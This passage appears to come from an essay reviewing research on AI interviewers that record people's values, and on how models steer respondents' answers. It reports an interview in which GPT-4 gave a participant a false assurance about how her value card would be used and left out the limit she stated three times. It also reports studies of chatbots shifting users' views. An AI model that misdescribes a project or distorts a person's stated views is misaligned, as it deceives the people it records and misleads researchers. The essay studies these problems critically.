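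Some respondents changed their minds after reading the model's explanations. One man had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up, and explained that it wasn't something he thought about. He said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues believe that the fluent explanation made him doubt a value he held. A woman who had given 5 to caring for nature also got a 2 from the model, and thought this was fair because she cared a lot but did little about it. A recognition test would count both responses as agreement, even though the model may have talked him out of a value, while she seems to have noticed something true about herself.

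### Interviewing the same person twice

If the value is really the respondent's, a second interview should usually find it again. None of the studies described here interviewed people about their values twice, but one measured consistency on an easier task. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults the same survey questions two weeks apart, and people picked the same answer 79.5% of the time. Answers in a laddering interview are probably less consistent, because people have to find their own words and the questions vary.

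When a person mentions the same value in two interviews, the match is weaker evidence if the value is common. In Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews about meaning, 79% of people mentioned connection or belonging. If we interviewed two strangers, both would mention it about 62% of the time (0.79 × 0.79). A person's two interviews therefore have to match more often than interviews with two different people.

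People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it. A better test would start the second interview from a different choice, such as a phone contract instead of a bottle, and use a different interviewer. If that chain also ended in responsibility to family, memory would be a less likely explanation. If it ended in a different value, the first could still be real, since people have several values and don't apply them all to every choice.

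### Predicting choices after five minutes of questions

Prediction is a harder test because it doesn't rely on the respondent's approval. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave GPT-4 five minutes to find out what a person wanted, then tested its predictions on new cases. The 388 participants each considered one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up cases for others to judge. For comparison, another group wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted.

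Participants and GPT-4 then answered the same new cases separately. GPT-4 gave the probability that the participant would say yes. An answer of 80% for a particular theft scored 0.8 if the participant approved of the theft and 0.2 if they didn't.

Asking questions improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects compared with knowing nothing about the person, although for email addresses only the made-up cases clearly helped. Questions also beat the written paragraph in most comparisons, but with only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, Li and colleagues couldn't establish that advantage for the moral cases.

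The yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every subject, which shows a limit of this test. GPT-4 can predict whether someone will excuse a theft from a large company if the record shows that they excused several similar thefts, even if it doesn't include their reasons. A record that contained only verdicts could therefore pass a prediction test without containing a value.

People's own statements can also mislead. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In that part of the study, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though this may have been noise. A respondent could also sincerely approve a values card and then make a choice that contradicts it.

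A recorded value might also predict later choices because the interview changed those choices. Li and colleagues compared how many people said yes to each new case after talking to GPT-4 with how many did after writing a paragraph, and saw no effect. But this comparison would detect only an overall shift in one direction. If the questions made some people more tolerant of theft and others less, the totals could stay the same. Writing a paragraph also makes people spell out what they want, so it could change their choices in the same way as an interview.

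### Two hours of interview, and a game for money

Park and colleagues ran a much larger test. Each participant spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then took surveys on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The interviewer began by asking for the participant's life story. It followed the script of the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and added follow-up questions. Claude Opus 5.5 later read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person.

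| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between predictions from demographics and people's own consistency. People often cite an earlier version of this work as showing 85% accuracy, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the figure was relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers predicted correctly. Calculated the same way, the current result is 87% for interviews and 76% for demographics alone, so the 87% figure makes the interview sound more informative than it is.

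Much of this accuracy probably comes from facts about people's lives. For about one question in ten, the person had already given the answer in the interview, and for about four in ten they had said something that let the model infer it. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Scores on such a broad prediction test would barely depend on whether the interviewer had asked the last few "why" questions. In pilot tests, the AI's transcripts also worked as well as those of trained human interviewers, but for the same reason this is weak evidence about the depth of its interviews.

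Participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to another player. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews were off by an average of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice every time. When people played again two weeks later, they differed from their own first choices by only 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that people may express values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, which makes their report of this failure more credible.

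If they are right, someone could speak movingly about generosity, approve a card about it and keep the money. But the model may be at fault. Its simulated players came closer than real people to the choices that earn the most, so it might have predicted selfish behaviour even from a faithful account of a generous person. The researchers could check this by having people predict the choices from the transcripts.

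### Six experts reading the same interview

A coder doesn't depend on the respondent's approval or later behaviour, but must be able to find values in a long conversation. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts and models do this. The researchers used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, independently chose the most prominent values from a list of 58. The researchers grouped these into Schwartz's ten broad types and used a majority vote to find the top three for each interview.

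The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. To find out how well a model could be expected to do, Kostina and colleagues compared each expert with the other five. They then compared four open models with the majority view.

| Coder | Overlap in the top three | Agreement on their order |
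|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3 | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 35% |
| Mistral Small | 50% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 25% | 18% |

Picking three of the ten types at random would give an overlap of about 30%. The best model identified the top three almost as well as an expert did, but was much worse at ranking them. Twelve interviews is also a very small sample.

If six experts can't agree on what a two-hour interview reveals, one coder's disagreement with a values card is weak evidence that the card is wrong. Agreement is also less informative if the same model interviews and codes, as Claude did in Anthropic's study. All four models found the value "security" much more often than the experts did. A model with this tendency could put security on the wine-cooler drinker's card and then find it again in the transcript. Asking the model several times wouldn't help.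 Llama's answers varied less across reworded instructions than the experts' answers varied from one expert to another, but Llama agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with each other.

### Reasons made up on request

Even if a card passes the coding test and the respondent approves it, the respondent could still have made up the value because somebody asked for one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their choices, and give a plausible reason instead. In one experiment, they showed shoppers four identical pairs of stockings and asked which was the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

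The wine-cooler drinker's first answer, habit, may therefore have been the full explanation, and the rest of the chain may have been a respectable story for the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, because both rely on the same common ideas about why people do things. This could be one reason so many people mention family and belonging.

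Research on constructed preferences suggests a further problem, that there may be no settled preference to report. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small win over a long shot at a larger one, but put a higher price on the long shot, so which bet they prefer depends on how the question is asked. Values may be more stable than preferences between bets, but asking people why they hold a value may also affect what they say. Yun and colleagues similarly point out that a tool for discovering people's values relies on the assumption of a stable self, when the conversation may be helping to construct that self. If someone chats during exams, the tool could record their stress as a lasting trait.

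Defenders of laddering can reply that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, which is different from being wrong about what they value. The respondent may have bought the small bottle because it was at the front of the fridge, and still care about spending the family's money well. This reply defends the value but not the rest of the means–end chain, which is supposed to explain the purchase. It also doesn't fully defend attentional policies, because reports of what people paid attention to while choosing describe the kind of mental process that Nisbett and Wilson thought people know little about.

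People can also discover what they value by putting it into words. Charles Taylor, whose account of values Klingefjord and colleagues use, thought that words partly shape what we feel matters, but that some are still truer to it than others. A respondent might try "thrift", feel that it isn't right, and settle on "looking after my family". If people were only inventing reasons, any respectable word should do. The woman who distinguished between caring about nature and doing something for it seems to have made this kind of discovery. But feeling that a word is right doesn't prove that it is, since the shoppers were confident too.

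### Choices made before the interview

People may sincerely endorse a reason they have just made up, so a respondent's agreement with the recorded value doesn't show whether they held it before the interview. A coder couldn't tell from the transcript either, because the words would be the same. Getting the same answer in a later interview helps only a little, since people can remember an invented reason or invent it again. Researchers could settle the matter by testing whether the value predicts respondents' choices, if they included choices made before the interview.

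| What the respondent did | Value fits earlier choices | Value fits later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered a value they already acted on | Yes | Yes |
| Invented a value, then adopted it | No | Yes |
| Invented a value, then forgot it | No | No |

Li and colleagues and Park and colleagues both waited until after the questioning to collect the choices they tried to predict, so their results can't distinguish between the first two rows.

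In a better design, people would make a series of small choices for real rewards several weeks before the interview. For example, they could choose between a voucher for themselves and a slightly smaller one for their household. The interview would then start with an unrelated topic, so that people wouldn't come up with a value based on the choices they remembered. After the interview, they would make a similar series of choices.

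Judges would predict both sets of choices twice, once from the full transcript and once with the value and the reasons leading to it removed. This would show whether the value adds anything to what judges can predict from facts such as having three children. If the value improved predictions of the earlier choices, the respondent probably held it all along. If it helped only with the later ones, the respondent probably adopted it during the interview. A value that people hold but rarely act on, like the woman's concern for nature, would fail this test, so a failure wouldn't prove that somebody had made the value up.

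For a researcher who wants to know why people buy small bottles, a value that began in the interview is an error. Such a value is less clearly an error in an alignment target, because Klingefjord and colleagues want values that people endorse on reflection, and people often reach those by talking to someone. A friend's question can lead a person to a value that is entirely their own, but whether a model's question can do the same depends on how much of the answer came from the model.

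## Whether the model steers what people say they value

An AI interviewer can influence a recorded value without arguing for anything. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a model chooses the questions, restates the answers, writes the card and writes the stories that other participants vote on. Each of these steps could have changed the result for the person who preferred the small wine cooler.

| Point of influence | What could happen |
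|---|---|
| Choice of probe | Asking why wasted money matters leads to the family budget. Asking what is wrong with throwing a drink away might lead to the environment. |
| Closed or leading question | "Is that because you have a family to think of?" needs only a yes. |
| Paraphrase | "I'm in charge of the budget" becomes "You want to protect your family", and the respondent lets it pass. |
| Wording of the card | The card praises generosity at home, although the respondent talked about spending money properly. |
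| Offer of an existing card | The respondent sees a stranger's card about thrift and accepts it because it is close enough. |
| Stories shown to voters | A narrator stops counting pennies and feels happier, so voters judge generosity wiser than thrift. |

Every interviewer steers the respondent to some extent, because choosing one question leaves others unasked. The important questions are whether another interviewer would have recorded a different value and whether the respondent could correct the record.

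### Only for fellow Christians

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview from their trial. The participant chose the scenario about a Christian girl considering an abortion. In her first message, she wrote that the girl shouldn't have one because life is sacred to God, the baby feels pain and has a soul, and abortion would be murder. A model rated this message the most ideological of the first messages about abortion.

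GPT-4 asked a participant to describe a decision in which her faith had guided her. She said that she once thought she was pregnant while at college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. GPT-4 replied that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", though she hadn't mentioned being torn. She then said that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. GPT-4 paraphrased this as valuing "the process of maturation and reflection", which kept the fact that she had reflected but left out what she had concluded.

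Later the interviewer switched to closed questions, asking whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, in almost the same words. We can't tell whether she would have mentioned confidence if the interviewer hadn't suggested it.

The interviewer then showed her a card titled Religious Adherence, under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She answered, "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and that ChatGPT would respect other people's beliefs in the same way. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The interviewer asked her to consider only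 her own conversations with ChatGPT. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value.

| What she said | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| The baby feels pain and has a soul | Nothing about the baby |
| She thinks of how others would feel and not just of herself | Nothing about other people |
| The Bible tells Christians what to do | Religious beliefs of any kind |
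| ChatGPT should encourage only Christians in their faith | No limit |

The missing limit is the most serious omission. Without it, a model that followed the card would help a Muslim user adhere to Islam, which is the opposite of what she asked for. Participants are supposed to be able to edit a card until they are satisfied, but she stated the limit three times and the interviewer never changed the card. The card also lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which neither she nor the interviewer had mentioned.

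The interviewer also got her final agreement by misdescribing the project. Its opening message had asked her to help decide how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, and the researchers wanted the cards to guide a model's replies to other people. But she was agreeing to a card for her own conversations.

The limit makes no practical difference in the scenario she chose, because the girl says she is a Christian. But Klingefjord and colleagues want cards to generalize to new situations, and they think having a model write them is an advantage because they can tune how specific the cards are. A more general card is more likely to lose limits like this one.

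If an interviewee wants a chatbot that supports believers of only one religion, a developer might reasonably refuse to build it. The developer can do that honestly by recording her value as she stated it and publishing the decision to exclude it. Rewriting her value and attributing the new version to her hides that decision.

We can't tell from one interview how often this happens. Klingefjord and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the interview in full, since most of the studies described here include only excerpts.

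### Getting beneath the slogan

Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as an example of the process working. They think people often pick up slogans about issues they haven't considered much, and that asking them about their own choices leads to something more personal. The participant did start by judging a stranger, and she described how frightened she had been at college only after further questions.

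They also argue that the same ideology can rest on different values. Someone who insists that organizations without bosses are better may want to hear from people with little power, or may think that large hierarchies are inefficient. Others adopt an ideology under peer pressure, or for the company of people who share a cause. The slogan is the same in each case, so an interviewer has to ask about the reasons. On this view, questions that move people away from their slogans are working as intended.

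That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't justify the card. The prompt that rated first messages counted "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideology. By that standard, a sincere belief that abortion kills a child is ideological no matter how long the person has thought about it. An interviewer can therefore make a record less ideological just by leaving the belief out.

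The voting took the record further from what she had said. The winning card in her part of the moral graph was Faith-Anchored Personal Growth, under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Some Christians would conclude from this that the girl should decide for herself. The participant might have accepted that card as wiser than hers, as most people in her position reportedly did, but it still differs from what she said.

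Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias "an obvious drawback", referring to the stories that GPT-4 writes for voters. They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' chats. This would help with the voting, but in the abortion interview the losses came earlier, in the paraphrases and the card.

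### Influence without an argument

Experiments with writing assistants show that a model can change people's opinions without debating them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Those people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

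*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in a journal in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The assistant suggested biased ways to complete participants' sentences, and their attitudes again moved towards its position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, on which many people already have opinions. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. If most interview respondents are also unaware of it, asking them whether the interviewer influenced them won't reveal much.

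Misleading questions can produce more false memories when a chatbot asks them. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared three ways of asking witnesses misleading questions. The questions produced false memories in 21.6% of responses to a survey, 26.8% of responses to a chatbot with a fixed script, and 36.4% of responses to a chatbot run by a language model. The language model sometimes told witnesses that their false answers were correct, which may explain part of the difference. AI interviewers that ask about values often affirm answers too, even though there is no event to check those answers against.

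People also change their answers when a machine simply gives a different one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. They had been told the AI was trained for this task, so they had some reason to defer to it. Respondents have less reason to believe a model knows their values, but one participant in Yun and colleagues' study gave up a value after reading a model's explanation.

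In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately built in the bias or the misleading questions. The results are best treated as an upper bound on how far an interviewer trying to be neutral would change people's minds in a similar amount of time. That bound doesn't apply to errors in the record, which can be wrong even when nobody's mind has changed. In the abortion interview, for example, the card was wrong even though the participant never changed her mind about other religions.

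### Three neutral models, one direction

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested models that were supposed to be neutral. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. After each dilemma, participants answered 19 items from Schwartz's values questionnaire, with different items each time.

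Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The three chatbots had the same instructions, which named no values and told them to help people think without recommending anything. Conversations lasted up to ten minutes.

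The researchers used items scored from 1 to 6 to calculate how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social values, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values.

| Chatbot | Shift in scale points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
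| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Rahman and colleagues point out that experiments designed to change people's values usually produce effects of about this size. The shift came mostly from higher scores for achievement and power, and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. How much people liked the chatbot didn't predict how far their scores shifted, so a good rating wouldn't show that an interviewer hadn't influenced someone's answers.

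The researchers think the most plausible starting explanation is that the models reflect the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy societies. Their experiment can't establish this, because people who talked to a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma and wrote messages instead of only reading. Thinking more about the job offer might have made personal ambition seem more important, in which case a conversation with a human could have had the same effect. An experiment that included one group talking to a human and another thinking alone for the same amount of time would separate these explanations.

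The shift was brief, but it matters because an AI interviewer records a person's values during the conversation or right after it. Rahman and colleagues make this point and recommend measuring values before the conversation or again after a delay. Their result fits an experiment by Teng and colleagues, which they summarize. In that experiment, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. But the neutral chats were about an unrelated topic, so this doesn't show that a neutral conversation about the moral question itself would have no effect.

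### The missing experiment

No study seems to have randomly assigned people to different interviewer models or prompts and then compared the values recorded. Rahman and colleagues randomized the model, but their chatbots discussed somebody else's dilemma and didn't ask people what they valued. In the exhibition experiment, researchers randomized the prompt, and visitors expressed more negative feelings and concerns with one prompt than with the other. The prompt therefore changed what a study would report, although the topic was an exercise system.

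Tirumala and colleagues also cite research in which different prompts greatly changed an interviewer's behaviour and questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), every participant in the second group answered four fixed follow-up questions as well as those the interviewer model wrote for them. But the interviewer ran on a single prompt, so the study can't show what participants would have said under a different one.

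*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the data that such a comparison needs. The team ran 15 studies with 450 people, using five AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI in office work. They compared the interviewers on measures such as how much relevant material each one got and how many leading questions it asked. Someone could now use the same transcripts to check whether the five interviewers also drew out different views from people. With about 30 people for each interviewer and topic, only large differences would be detectable.

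Ivey and colleagues also built simulated participants, which predicted the interviewers' performance with real people well (an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures). They can't replace the missing experiment, because although they vary in six traits, including memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose sensitive information, they don't vary in how readily they go along with a suggestion. Researchers can therefore use them to count an interviewer's leading questions, but not to find out how those questions affect people.

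The experiment would need relatively few people. If one version of an interviewer recorded a religious value for 50% of people and another did so for 55%, the standard formula shows that researchers would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people, so it could have compared dozens of versions. One group of human coders would have to classify all the values without knowing which version had recorded them. Otherwise, a difference between the models' labels could be mistaken for a difference between people.

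### Humans steer too

Human interviewers also steer people's answers. In Wuttke and colleagues' seminar study, the students accounted for most of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. A fair evaluation therefore compares one model's bias with the combined bias of a team of people.

Suppose we want to know what share of a population holds some value. Each interviewer has a bias that raises or lowers the share they record, and these biases have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If 25 interviewers each do the same number of interviews, their biases partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average is 5/√25, or 1 point. If one model does all the interviews and its bias is typically as large as a single interviewer's, no other biases offset it, and the standard deviation stays at 5 points.

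More interviews reduce sampling error but not bias. If half the population holds the value and we pick respondents at random, sampling error and bias together give these typical errors in percentage points.

| Number of interviews | 25 human interviewers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The main advantage of AI interviewers is that they can do tens of thousands of interviews, but here almost all of the benefit comes from the first few thousand. The bigger sample would also give researchers a misleadingly small margin of error, since the usual formula only covers sampling error.

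These figures assume that the human biases are independent and average out to zero, and that the model's bias is the same throughout and typically as large as one person's. All of these assumptions are open to doubt. Interviewers who went to the same universities and took the same training probably share some habits. If their biases have a correlation of 0.2, the combined bias of 25 interviewers has a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 1, and a model with a typical bias of 2 points would be less biased than the team. Nobody has measured these biases for interviews about values, so the 5-point figure is only an illustration.

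Some evidence supports the assumption that a model brings the same habits to every interview. Rahman and colleagues measured how similar messages about the same dilemma were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Each chatbot's messages to different people scored 0.88 to 0.90, while the people's messages scored 0.49 to 0.56.

Researchers could measure a constant bias once, by comparing the model with a varied team of human interviewers on a few thousand people, and then correct for it. A constant bias would also cancel out in comparisons between groups. If a model raises the share of people who mention religion by 5 points among both Trump and Biden voters, the measured gap between them is still correct. But an AI interviewer adapts to each person, and it might ask churchgoers more about their faith than it asks everyone else. The bias would then differ between groups and distort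 the comparison.

### What the safeguards can catch

The easiest safeguard is to instruct the model to stay neutral. Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt forbids the interviewer to suggest answers, which should prevent the most obvious leading questions if the model follows it. But Rahman and colleagues' chatbots also had neutral instructions, and people's reported values still shifted. Even when a prompt stops a model from recommending anything, the model still has to choose what to bring up.

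Researchers could also divide the interviews among several models. With three models whose biases are independent, the standard deviation in the example would fall from 5 points to 2.9. If the biases had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 4.7. The three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment all moved people in the same direction, so averaging their results would have left a shift of about 0.38 scale points. Using several models is still worthwhile because disagreement between them reveals a problem, although agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

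Transcript audits can find individual bad questions. *SparkMe* used a language model to score every question from its study with 70 workers for whether it introduced new content, assumed something or judged an answer. SparkMe and MimiTalk both averaged about 2.96 or higher out of 3, and only five questions got the lowest score. One of those five, from SparkMe, began, "It's interesting that prompt writing has become an important skill for you."

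That is reassuring about the wording of the questions, but this kind of audit would miss most of what went wrong in the abortion interview. The interviewer gave a false assurance about how the card would be used and failed to edit the card, and neither error was a leading question. An auditor would have to compare the finished card with the whole conversation and list every limit the respondent stated that the card omits. People should do at least some of this work, because a model that audits another model may share its assumptions and so overlook them.

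Cards in the respondent's own words would have preserved "only with fellow Christians", but they would be harder to merge. As a compromise, a card could keep its general wording and add a separate line for limits, which the model would have to copy from the respondent word for word. Two cards would then match only if their limits also matched.

Even a respondent's own words may come from the model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same chatbot had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The participant in the abortion interview likewise repeated the interviewer's phrases about confidence and alignment. A stricter rule would let a card quote only phrases the respondent used before the interviewer did. A program could check this, but it wouldn't detect ideas the respondent took from the interviewer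 and reworded.

The remaining points of influence need their own checks. Before offering respondents an existing card, the program could ask them to choose between it and the card from their own interview, with neither labeled. It could test the stories by showing half the voters one in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally appealing one in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most voters in both groups say the person became wiser, they are responding to the story, and the graph shouldn't have an edge in either direction.
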